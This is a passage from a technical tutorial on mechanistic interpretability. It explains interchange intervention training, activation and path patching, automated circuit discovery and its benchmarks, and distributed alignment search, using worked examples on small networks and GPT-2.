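which is above the threshold. After this single update, all 32 swaps give the right output, and the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs are unchanged.

If the loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for swaps of that variable. It can also be one when the loss is above zero, as with the updated "and" network, which passes every swap. In practice, training covers only a sample of pairs, and a match on those may not extend to others.

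Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training (IIT) on a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a square, where the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The alignment assigns each digit's value to the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network. Some digits never appeared in some positions during training, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test used those missing cases. One version of IIT swapped activations only within the same position, while another could also move a digit's activations to a different position.

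| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new cases | IIA, training data | IIA, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| IIT, swaps within a position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT, swaps across positions | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

The set of swaps used in training matters as much as the loss. The map for the network in the middle row would look almost perfect if tested only on inputs like those in training. Training with swaps across positions fixed it, probably because they required the network to represent a digit the same way wherever it appears.

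IIT in this form changes the full network. The resulting map may fit the changed network very well, but only because researchers trained the network to match it, so it doesn't show how the network worked before. To explain an existing network, researchers have to keep it fixed and train the proxy instead.

### Proxies trained against a frozen network

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for networks that judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They wanted to predict how a network's judgement would change if, say, a review had praised the service instead of criticising it. Their data included reviews that people had rewritten to change one such concept and, as far as possible, nothing else.

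The proxy learns to give the same output as the frozen network on ordinary reviews. In one version, it also learns from swaps. Let x be a review, x̃ the rewritten review, and H the part of the proxy that the researchers have reserved for the concept. The additional loss is

Loss( N(x̃), P(x, H ← H from another review) )

where the other review can be any one that has the desired value of the concept. The proxy still reads the original text, so it can learn about the change only through H. This forces it to store the concept there.

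The method did very well on a benchmark for estimating such effects. But the map pairs an edit inside the proxy with a rewritten input to the full network, so H doesn't correspond to any particular place in that network. The proxy can be used to predict the effect of rewording a review, but it doesn't show which activations to edit to change how the full network handles service.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, also matched edits inside the two models. Their frozen network classifies images paired with text, for example judging whether a meme is offensive. Its encoder turns the input into a vector, and a small classifier turns the vector into an answer. The proxy passes this vector to GPT-2 small, a language model that writes an explanation. Another module compresses GPT-2's output scores into a new vector and sends it to a second classifier with the same design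 as the first.

Training the proxy combines four losses, which favor explanations like those people wrote, answers like the frozen network's, matching answers after neurons are swapped in the two classifiers, and similar weights in the two classifiers. Each step swaps a random 20% of the neurons, so over many steps training almost certainly swaps every neuron. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the proxy is a causal abstraction of the frozen network if the two classifiers have identical weights and respond identically to swaps.

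The proof depends mainly on the two classifiers being identical and receiving the same vector, because they will then respond in the same way to every matching swap, whatever the explanation contains. The second classifier also receives a summary of the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary. This summary can carry information missing from the text the model writes, which is all that users get after training. The theorem supports the claim that the proxy reproduces the frozen classifier's responses, but a separate test is needed to show whether a written explanation gives the real reasons for an answer.

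### What a trained match leaves undecided

A linear bridge can translate perfectly between models that take different steps. Suppose two models add three numbers, and both keep a, b and c in their residual streams. The sparse model also computes S = a + b and outputs S + c. The dense model computes T = b + c and outputs a + T. A decoder can produce T by adding b and c and ignoring S, or by computing S − a + c. Both formulas give the correct T on every ordinary input, so both have zero reconstruction loss, and every hybrid outputs the correct sum.

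But the decoders carry edits over differently. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, raising S from 3 to 9 changes the sparse model's output from 7 to 13. If the decoder ignores S, the dense model's output stays at 7. If the decoder uses S − a + c, T rises from 6 to 12 and the output is 13. The linear decoder with the smallest squared weights, among those that fit every ordinary input exactly, gives 11, which would look like a partial edit. The training data don't distinguish between these decoders because S always equals a + b in them, whereas the edit changes S alone. Even an output of 13 doesn't show that the dense model computes a + b, because the edit entered that model through b + c.

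The parts inside a matched layer can differ too. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder to imitate one of these MLPs, with the same number of features and the same limit on active ones, so an exact copy was possible. The transcoder's normalised error fell to about 1%, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was only 0.71. They also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. An edit to one dense neuron would then have no single counterpart in the sparse model, even where the two layers' outputs agree.

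Comparing circuits in the two models can serve as a check, but the result depends heavily on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and weight-sparse models trained on the same simple proofs. The circuits shared few connections, in some comparisons hardly more than expected by chance. Their ten highest-ranked attention heads overlapped much more, but much of that overlap disappeared when heads with tied scores were ordered at random.

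Predictions that the models weren't trained to satisfy are better evidence. In one sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close one bracket where it should close two. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse model had no bridges to them, so the agreement can't come from training the models to match, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

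The corresponding test for a bridged pair is to make many edits that were not used in training and compare the dense model's response with the sparse model's. The comparison should cover the whole output distribution, since any edit that favours the expected answer could make it more likely. It should also include edits that should not change the answer. Running the sparse model for only one block and then returning to the dense model tests whether that block does the same job in both. In the addition example, adding swaps of S to the bridge training would rule out the decoder that ignores S, but the bridge would then need to be tested on other kinds of swaps.

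IIT can also supply a control for the bridge method. Geiger and colleagues trained two versions of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one with IIT and the other on extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences. Both gave nearly perfect answers, but only the IIT version had a high IIA for the intended variable at the chosen place. One could bridge the same kind of proxy to each version and try to edit that variable at that place. If the edits seemed to work equally well in both, their success would not be evidence that the full network represents the variable there.

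## Finding causal roles by testing components

Shared components, decoder vectors and trained bridges all provide a map before anyone has tested what a component does. A hypothesised algorithm or a separately trained second model has none of these, so researchers have to match the components by experiment.

### Matching components by their effects

The procedure starts with a behaviour and a metric for it, such as the logit difference in IOI. One then builds pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. For each pair, one runs the proxy on the first input, patches in one component's value from the second, and records how much the output changes. The changes for all pairs form that component's profile. Repeating this in the full network gives a second set of profiles. A proxy component and a full-network component with equal profiles are candidates for a match.

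In the earlier two-step sum, the proxy computes S = a + b, and the network averages two neurons, u and v, that each hold a + b. Here, a third neuron, w, holds c. The first input is always a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, and the second changes one of these numbers. The table gives the change in the output after each patch.

| Patched component | a changes from 1 to 5 | b changes from 2 to 7 | c changes from 4 to 7 |
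|---|---|---|---|
| S (proxy) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| c (proxy) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| u (network) | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| v (network) | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| w (network) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| u and v together | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron w matches c. No single neuron matches S, but u and v each have S's profile at half the size, and patching both at once reproduces it exactly. S should therefore align with the pair.

A joint match can also arise in other ways. If one neuron held a and another held b, patching both would again give 4, 5 and 0, but the first neuron alone would respond only to changes in a and the second only to changes in b. Setting S to 9 would then require two values that add up to 9, rather than a value of 9 in both neurons. Alternatively, one neuron might compute a + b and pass it to a second neuron, which passes it to the output. Patching either or both would give 4, 5 and 0, so an edit needs to change only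 one. When one proxy component matches several in the network, the individual and joint profiles together usually show which of these cases applies.

Testing every group of components is rarely possible. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs, so in practice researchers test only groups of plausible candidates. Unrelated components can also have similar profiles by chance if there are few input pairs, so a match needs to be checked on input pairs that weren't used to find it.

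### What a pair of inputs can isolate

Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that carry information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that carry information about the language. Neither patch finds components that only detect factual statements about places, because all three sentences are such statements.

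Even a well-chosen pair of prompts may not reveal which computation the model performs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda ran GPT-2 small on two IOI prompts that differ only in which of the two people gives the bag, and copied the residual stream from one run into the other, one layer and one token at a time. In early layers, copying at the giver's token affected the output. Around layers 7 and 8, the relevant information moved to the last token. The results don't show whether the model detected at the giver's token that the name was a repeat and then moved that result, or moved the name itself and compared names at the last token.

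Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads that detect the repeated name pass on its position or its identity. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the heads that receive this signal. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. The short algorithm for IOI has the name as its variable. Since writing a different name into these heads would do little, an alignment with them has to translate "John" into a position.

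Reward models, which score how good an answer is, learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses these ready-made pairs directly for patching. However, the two answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, so a large effect would show that a component contributes to the preference but not which property it represents.

The results also depend on how the output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component adds to the residual stream and therefore, roughly, to the logits. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference is misleading if it is, say, 3 on one input and −3 on the other, because a patch that merely breaks the model can bring the difference to 0 and so seem to restore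 half the behaviour. Looking at each name's logit separately helps to expose this.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

A *clean* input produces the behaviour and a *corrupted* input does not. *Denoising* copies a component's value from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

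To see why, suppose two components A and B are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one. They may be parallel paths joined by OR, so that either is enough, or by AND, so that the output needs both, or their contributions may add up, as those of u and v do. The table shows the output in each case.

| Experiment | OR: 4 × max(A, B) | AND: 4 × min(A, B) | Sum: 2A + 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
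| Clean run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean run, A and B corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A clean | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted run, A and B clean | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With OR, noising A changes nothing, because B still gives the full output of 4. Someone who only noised one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Denoising A restores the full output, so A is sufficient but not necessary. With AND, noising A removes the whole output and denoising it restores nothing, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

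How components combine affects how to carry an edit over from a proxy to the full network. If the proxy has one variable where the network has two components, A and B, joined by OR, editing A alone can only switch the behaviour on. If they are joined by AND, editing A alone can only switch it off. Aligning the variable with both components and setting both allows the edit to switch the behaviour on or off in either case.

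Denoising also tends to miss the earlier parts of a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head does not restore it, because the word at the second position is still wrong. Denoising the neuron fully restores it, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's clean output. A component that passes the denoising test therefore carries enough information to restore the behaviour, but other components may have computed that information.

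In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues sort *edges*, the connections from one component to another, by running the same search with noising and with denoising. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as additive. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the OR edges into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, and the AND edges typically came from heads with different functions, as one would expect if the sorting works. The sorting depends on the two searches returning circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, additive edges end up in the wrong class. The method also can't identify other relations, such as XOR.

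### Backup components

Both paths in an OR circuit are active from the start, whereas a *backup* component, like those in the IOI circuit, takes over only when another component fails. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the damaged network and identified the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like the main heads, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied the repeated name.

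Ablating an important component can make it look unimportant if backup components compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a backup replaces 2.1 of that, ablating the head lowers the difference by only 0.9. That effect is still visible, but a proxy without the backup would predict a drop of 3, more than three times the actual effect.

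Wang and colleagues suspect that backups come from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one. Nanda reports anecdotal evidence that models trained without dropout also have some redundancy, though less. Recording what later components do during an ablation is therefore useful. If another head's output shifts sharply in the direction of the ablated head's output, either the map has to include that head or the edit has to hold it fixed.

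### Following one path at a time

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which measures a component's direct effect. Ordinary patching changes a component's value for everything downstream. To find a head's direct effect on the output, path patching first records every head's output on the original input. It then replaces the chosen head's output with its value on another input and holds all other heads at their recorded values. The change can reach the output through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through another head. In the example above, path patching would give the full 3, because the backup cannot respond.

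The same method works with another head as the target, which can show how two components, A and B, relate. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components cannot distinguish these two cases. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

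Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. They then give the original input to the paths that a hypothesis calls important and a different input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. The main obstacle is the number of paths, which doubles with each layer because the signal can either go through the layer or bypass it in the residual stream. GPT-2 small alternates 12 attention layers with 12 MLPs, so it has 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths even if one treats each layer as a single unit.

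Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of *induction heads*, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model. If "Nathan" occurred earlier, such a head helps to predict "athan" after a new "N". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token. The researchers scored the account on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example. The paths in the standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths from the same few tokens through all the first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. An edit based only on the standard paths would have missed most of what the induction heads respond to, though the account may well be right about which heads are involved.

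### Automating the search

Tracing paths by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each edge into a component, it replaces the signal on that edge with its value on a corrupted input. If the KL divergence from the full network's output rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

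ACDC saves researchers time but little computation, because it runs the network at least once for every edge it tests. Its results also depend on the order of testing. If two paths are joined by OR, so that either one is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Reversing the order reverses which path it keeps. Either circuit reproduces the clean output, but someone who used it to switch off the behaviour would edit only one of the two paths, and the full network would still produce the behaviour through the other.

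ACDC's results also depend on the threshold, the measure and the corrupted inputs. It did poorly on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, but recovered their circuits perfectly when zeros replaced the corrupted values. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the right name's score, and ACDC recovered such heads only at very small thresholds. *APP* (2025) describes noise and missing negative components as weaknesses of automatically found circuits in general. A proxy without the negative heads will show a stronger preference for the right name than the full network does, even if every head it contains is correct.

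### Estimating patches from gradients

*Attribution patching* replaces thousands of separate experiments with an estimate. For denoising, Nanda's formula is

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

where the gradient gives the change in the measure per unit of change in the activation, on the corrupted input. Two forward passes supply all the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that the approximation is about 30,000 times faster.

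The estimate assumes that the measure changes in proportion to the activation. In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimate worked well for single heads and most layers but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Patching either of these makes a large change, and normalisation makes the effect of a large change far from proportional. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with real patches.

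The gradient can also be zero for a component that matters. Suppose two paths combine as 4 × min(A + B, 1), a version of OR that has gradients. On the clean input, A and B are both 1, so their sum is 2, and the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both, and a gradient-based estimate of noising gives both a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem with *integrated gradients*. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge from component p to component q as

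(corrupted output of p − clean output of p) · average gradient at q

where the average runs over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, and the gradient is that of a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. In the OR example, blending moves A and B from 0 to 1 together. The output's gradient is 4 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so it averages 2, and corrupting either path gets an estimated effect of −2. The two estimates add up to −4, which is the true effect of corrupting both. With five blends, the number Hanna and colleagues used, the estimate is cruder, at −1.6 each, but both paths still show up. Exact noising of one path at a time would have missed them.

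Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with exact patching and with plain *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses only the gradient on the clean input. They tested all three on six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, where 1 means that a circuit performs as well as the full network. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task needs. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, however, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6 when they used the logit difference. Integrated gradients are usually worth the extra passes, but on some tasks EAP-IG still misses important edges.

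### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on a common benchmark. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating single variables. The circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The main score is the area between the circuits' faithfulness, measured by logit difference, and a perfect 1. Lower scores are better, and faithfulness above 1 is penalised as much as faithfulness the same distance below it. A second score instead rewards high performance.

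The table gives some of the published scores, with a simple average over all eleven combinations of model and task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | too slow for most |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
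| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

EAP-IG did best on average, slightly ahead of plain EAP. Exact patching was best on one model and far behind on another. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues mention that they had to run it on fewer examples, and that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason fits the OR example, in which exact noising missed both paths. But plain EAP also scores edges separately and did much better than exact patching on Qwen, so the small number of examples may matter more.

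The scores are not very informative about small circuits. The area gives equal weight to every percentage point of edges, so 90% of the weight falls on circuits with more than a tenth of the network's edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards would score about 0.07, the same as the best average in the table. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, already too many to read comfortably. Faithfulness at the intended size is more useful than the area for choosing a method to build a compact proxy.

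### How stable the results are

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether the same search finds the same circuit twice. They first used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

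An average can still be precise with variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But when a search uses averages to choose which edges to keep, even a small error can change whether it keeps an edge near the cut-off.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on three tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. When they redrew the examples at random from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, the index averaged 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. It averaged 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The circuits gave a different answer from the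 full network on 44% of inputs with redrawn examples, 30% with new datasets and 15% with paraphrases. The figures for paraphrases leave out subject–verb agreement, on which many circuits did badly, so they probably look better than they would with that task included.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of EAP-IG combined scores across examples differently and used different replacement values. One returned 28 edges and the other 10, and they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full network on about 20% of inputs, so that test is no basis for choosing between them, even though they would lead to quite different edits.

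The results for IOI in the same model are weaker evidence because the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of inputs. Circuits that fit so badly might be expected to differ, so we can learn little from them about the stability of good ones. The comparison also counts every edge equally, so a stable core could exist alongside edges that change between repetitions, as Méloux and colleagues mention. They recommend repeating the search on redrawn data and reporting the overlap. For an intervention map, one can also keep only the components that return in most repetitions, then confirm those with real patches.

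### Equal effects on one task

A profile covers only the behaviour and inputs in the experiment, so two components with the same profile can do different things elsewhere. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found two kinds of heads that detect the repeated name, duplicate token heads and induction heads, and both pass on the position of its first occurrence. Either kind could therefore match the same step of the algorithm on IOI prompts. But on random text with repetitions, the duplicate token heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token, while the induction heads attend to the token after that copy and raise its score as the next word. Editing the induction heads to change which name counts as repeated could also disrupt the model's ability to continue repeated text.

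Hanna and colleagues measured how well circuits transfer between tasks. They compared a circuit for naming a thing's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", with a circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits' components overlap with a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, probably in part because the category circuit is much larger. Even so, the component overlap did not indicate which circuit would work on the other's task.

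Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the behaviour, so a claim about one dataset implies nothing about another. Nanda similarly distinguishes specific from general explanations and classes most patching work, including the IOI circuit, as specific. Someone who wants to use an edit more widely can extend the profiles with input pairs from other tasks the edit might affect. If the profiles of two matched components then differ, the match holds only for the original task. If they still agree, the match is better supported, but only for the tasks that the pairs cover.

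## Fitting a map to interventions

Activation patching can test neurons and attention heads one at a time, but not the infinitely many directions in a layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced one-by-one testing with an optimisation method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS starts with a hypothesised algorithm and adjusts its alignment with the network until swapping activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

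### The algorithm

The researcher first writes down the causal model, with a variable V such as "the first pair matches", and then chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k. DAS looks for k perpendicular directions in the activations at that place that together hold V. Let h_b and h_s be the activations there on a base input and a source input, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are the directions, each of length 1. A swap replaces h_b with

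h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

Multiplying by Rᵀ gives an activation's coordinates along the k directions, and multiplying by R turns a change in those coordinates back into a change in the neurons. The base run therefore gets the source's values along the k directions and keeps its own values along every direction perpendicular to them. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own directions and can take its value from a different source.

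The directions start out random. Training adjusts them to minimise

Σ CE( P(b, V ← s), N(b, R ← s) )

summed over pairs of a base b and a source s. The notation is the same as for IIA, except that the network's swap is now the one above, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The loss is of the same kind as in interchange intervention training, but DAS freezes the network and changes the alignment instead. The score at the end is IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

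### A network that needs rotating

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with another small network for logical "and". Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, which means that the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

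As before, the proxy's variables V₁ and V₂ copy x₁ and x₂. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping V₁ makes it true. V₂ is already true, so the proxy outputs "true". The matching swap of h₁ in the network fails because x₁ also contributes 0.34 to h₂, which the swap does not change.

We can undo the rotation by defining new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

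Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so the base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.94 − 0.34 = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.34 + 0.94 = 1.28.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
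| Base with h₁ swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false (wrong) |
| Base with y₁ swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true (right) |

Over all 32 swaps of one variable, exchanging neurons gives the wrong output twice, for an IIA of 93.75%, while exchanging the rotated coordinates always gives the correct output. A perfect score doesn't determine the angle, because the output only has to fall on the correct side of 1.8. Undoing a rotation of any angle from 14° to 23° gives the correct output on all 32 swaps. In this network we can read the true angle from the weights, which is rarely possible in a trained network.

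Geiger and colleagues then trained a small network on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs both match or both differ. When each layer had 16 neurons, DAS found directions in the first layer for both "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an IIA of 100%. Aligning the variables with groups of neurons gave at most 73%, and guessing would give about 50%. These scores come from the pairs used to fit the alignment, so they show that such directions exist but not how well they carry over to new pairs.

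### Choices that can mislead

DAS finds the best directions only within the set-up the researcher chose. In the network that compares pairs, IIA was 100% in the first layer but only 57% in the second. Someone who tried only the second layer might have concluded that the network never compares the pairs separately.

Late layers carry the opposite risk. Near the output, the last token's activation contains the answer, so copying all of it makes the network give the source's answer. In the MIB benchmark's multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues got 100% for the variable "answer" in Llama-3.1 8B by copying the whole vector at the best layer. This confirms that the answer passes through that vector, but it doesn't separate the answer from anything else the vector contains.

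The choice of token also matters, because DAS fails at a token that the information has not reached yet or that later computation no longer uses. A variable may span several tokens, so *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pools the activations over the whole phrase. It leaves out one position in German and Dutch because the verb comes at the end of the clause.

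Trying every layer and token reduces the risk of missing a variable, but the best of many scores is partly due to chance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) guards against this when searching for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. It screens four layers and two positions, compares random starts on 256 tuning pairs, and then scores the chosen alignment on 64 other pairs. With 64 pairs, an IIA of 90% would have a standard error of almost four percentage points.

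DAS may miss part of a variable if it uses too few dimensions. In the network that compares pairs, IIA was 88% with one dimension and 100% with eight. But if DAS uses too many dimensions, it may find a way to steer the output that has nothing to do with the variable. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which got the task right only half the time. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

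In the carry study, the subspace fitted to the carry took up 2,137 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions in one version of the model and 2,102 in another, even though a carry is a single yes-or-no variable. Swapping about half the stream can transfer much more than the carry. The study limits this by pairing inputs that have the same carry out of the column and whose answers differ in one digit but share the preceding digit.

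Poorly chosen pairs can make two different variables look the same. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the right answer is D, while the right answer to the source question is the second option. If the source question also uses A to D, swapping in either the position or the letter of its right answer should produce B. If it uses P to S instead, swapping in the position should still produce B, the second label in the base question, but swapping in the letter should produce Q. Mueller and colleagues therefore include pairs in which both the position and the letters change.

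Even a perfect score on good pairs can support the wrong description. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. They then kept that subspace fixed and searched inside it for the identities of the two words, and swapping these identities succeeded up to 98% of the time. The subspace seems to hold the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, the same check gave 51%, about chance, so that network does appear to store the relation itself.

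The optimisation can get stuck, so researchers usually run it from several random starts. A low score from one run is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent. High scores are easier to interpret against a baseline. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), for example, reports DAS results only as the margin over random subspaces and over a measure of how much a swap achieves through leaked information.

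### Learning the size of the subspace

Testing every possible size is impractical in a layer with thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size something that training can adjust. Their version, *Boundless DAS*, rotates the whole activation and gives each variable the coordinates between two movable boundaries, l and r. Coordinate number i takes this share of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

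share = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((r − i)/β)

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the boundaries are. With l = 0, r = 10 and β = 2, coordinate 8 takes 72% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 27%. These partial swaps allow gradient descent to adjust the boundaries. Training gradually lowers β, and at β = 0.1 the shares are practically 100% and 0%. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every share to 100% or 0%.

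They tested it on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four causal models that all solve the task. One checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and another checks both limits separately. A third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the last treats the range as a single variable.

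For the two models with separate limit checks, IIA reached or exceeded 85% at the best locations. The other two peaked at around 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two models and 60% for the others, so the gap between the pairs is wider relative to these baselines than in the raw scores. This was an early sign that DAS could work on a language model not trained for the task. However, the test compared only four hypotheses, and the two that did well overlap, since the second contains the first.

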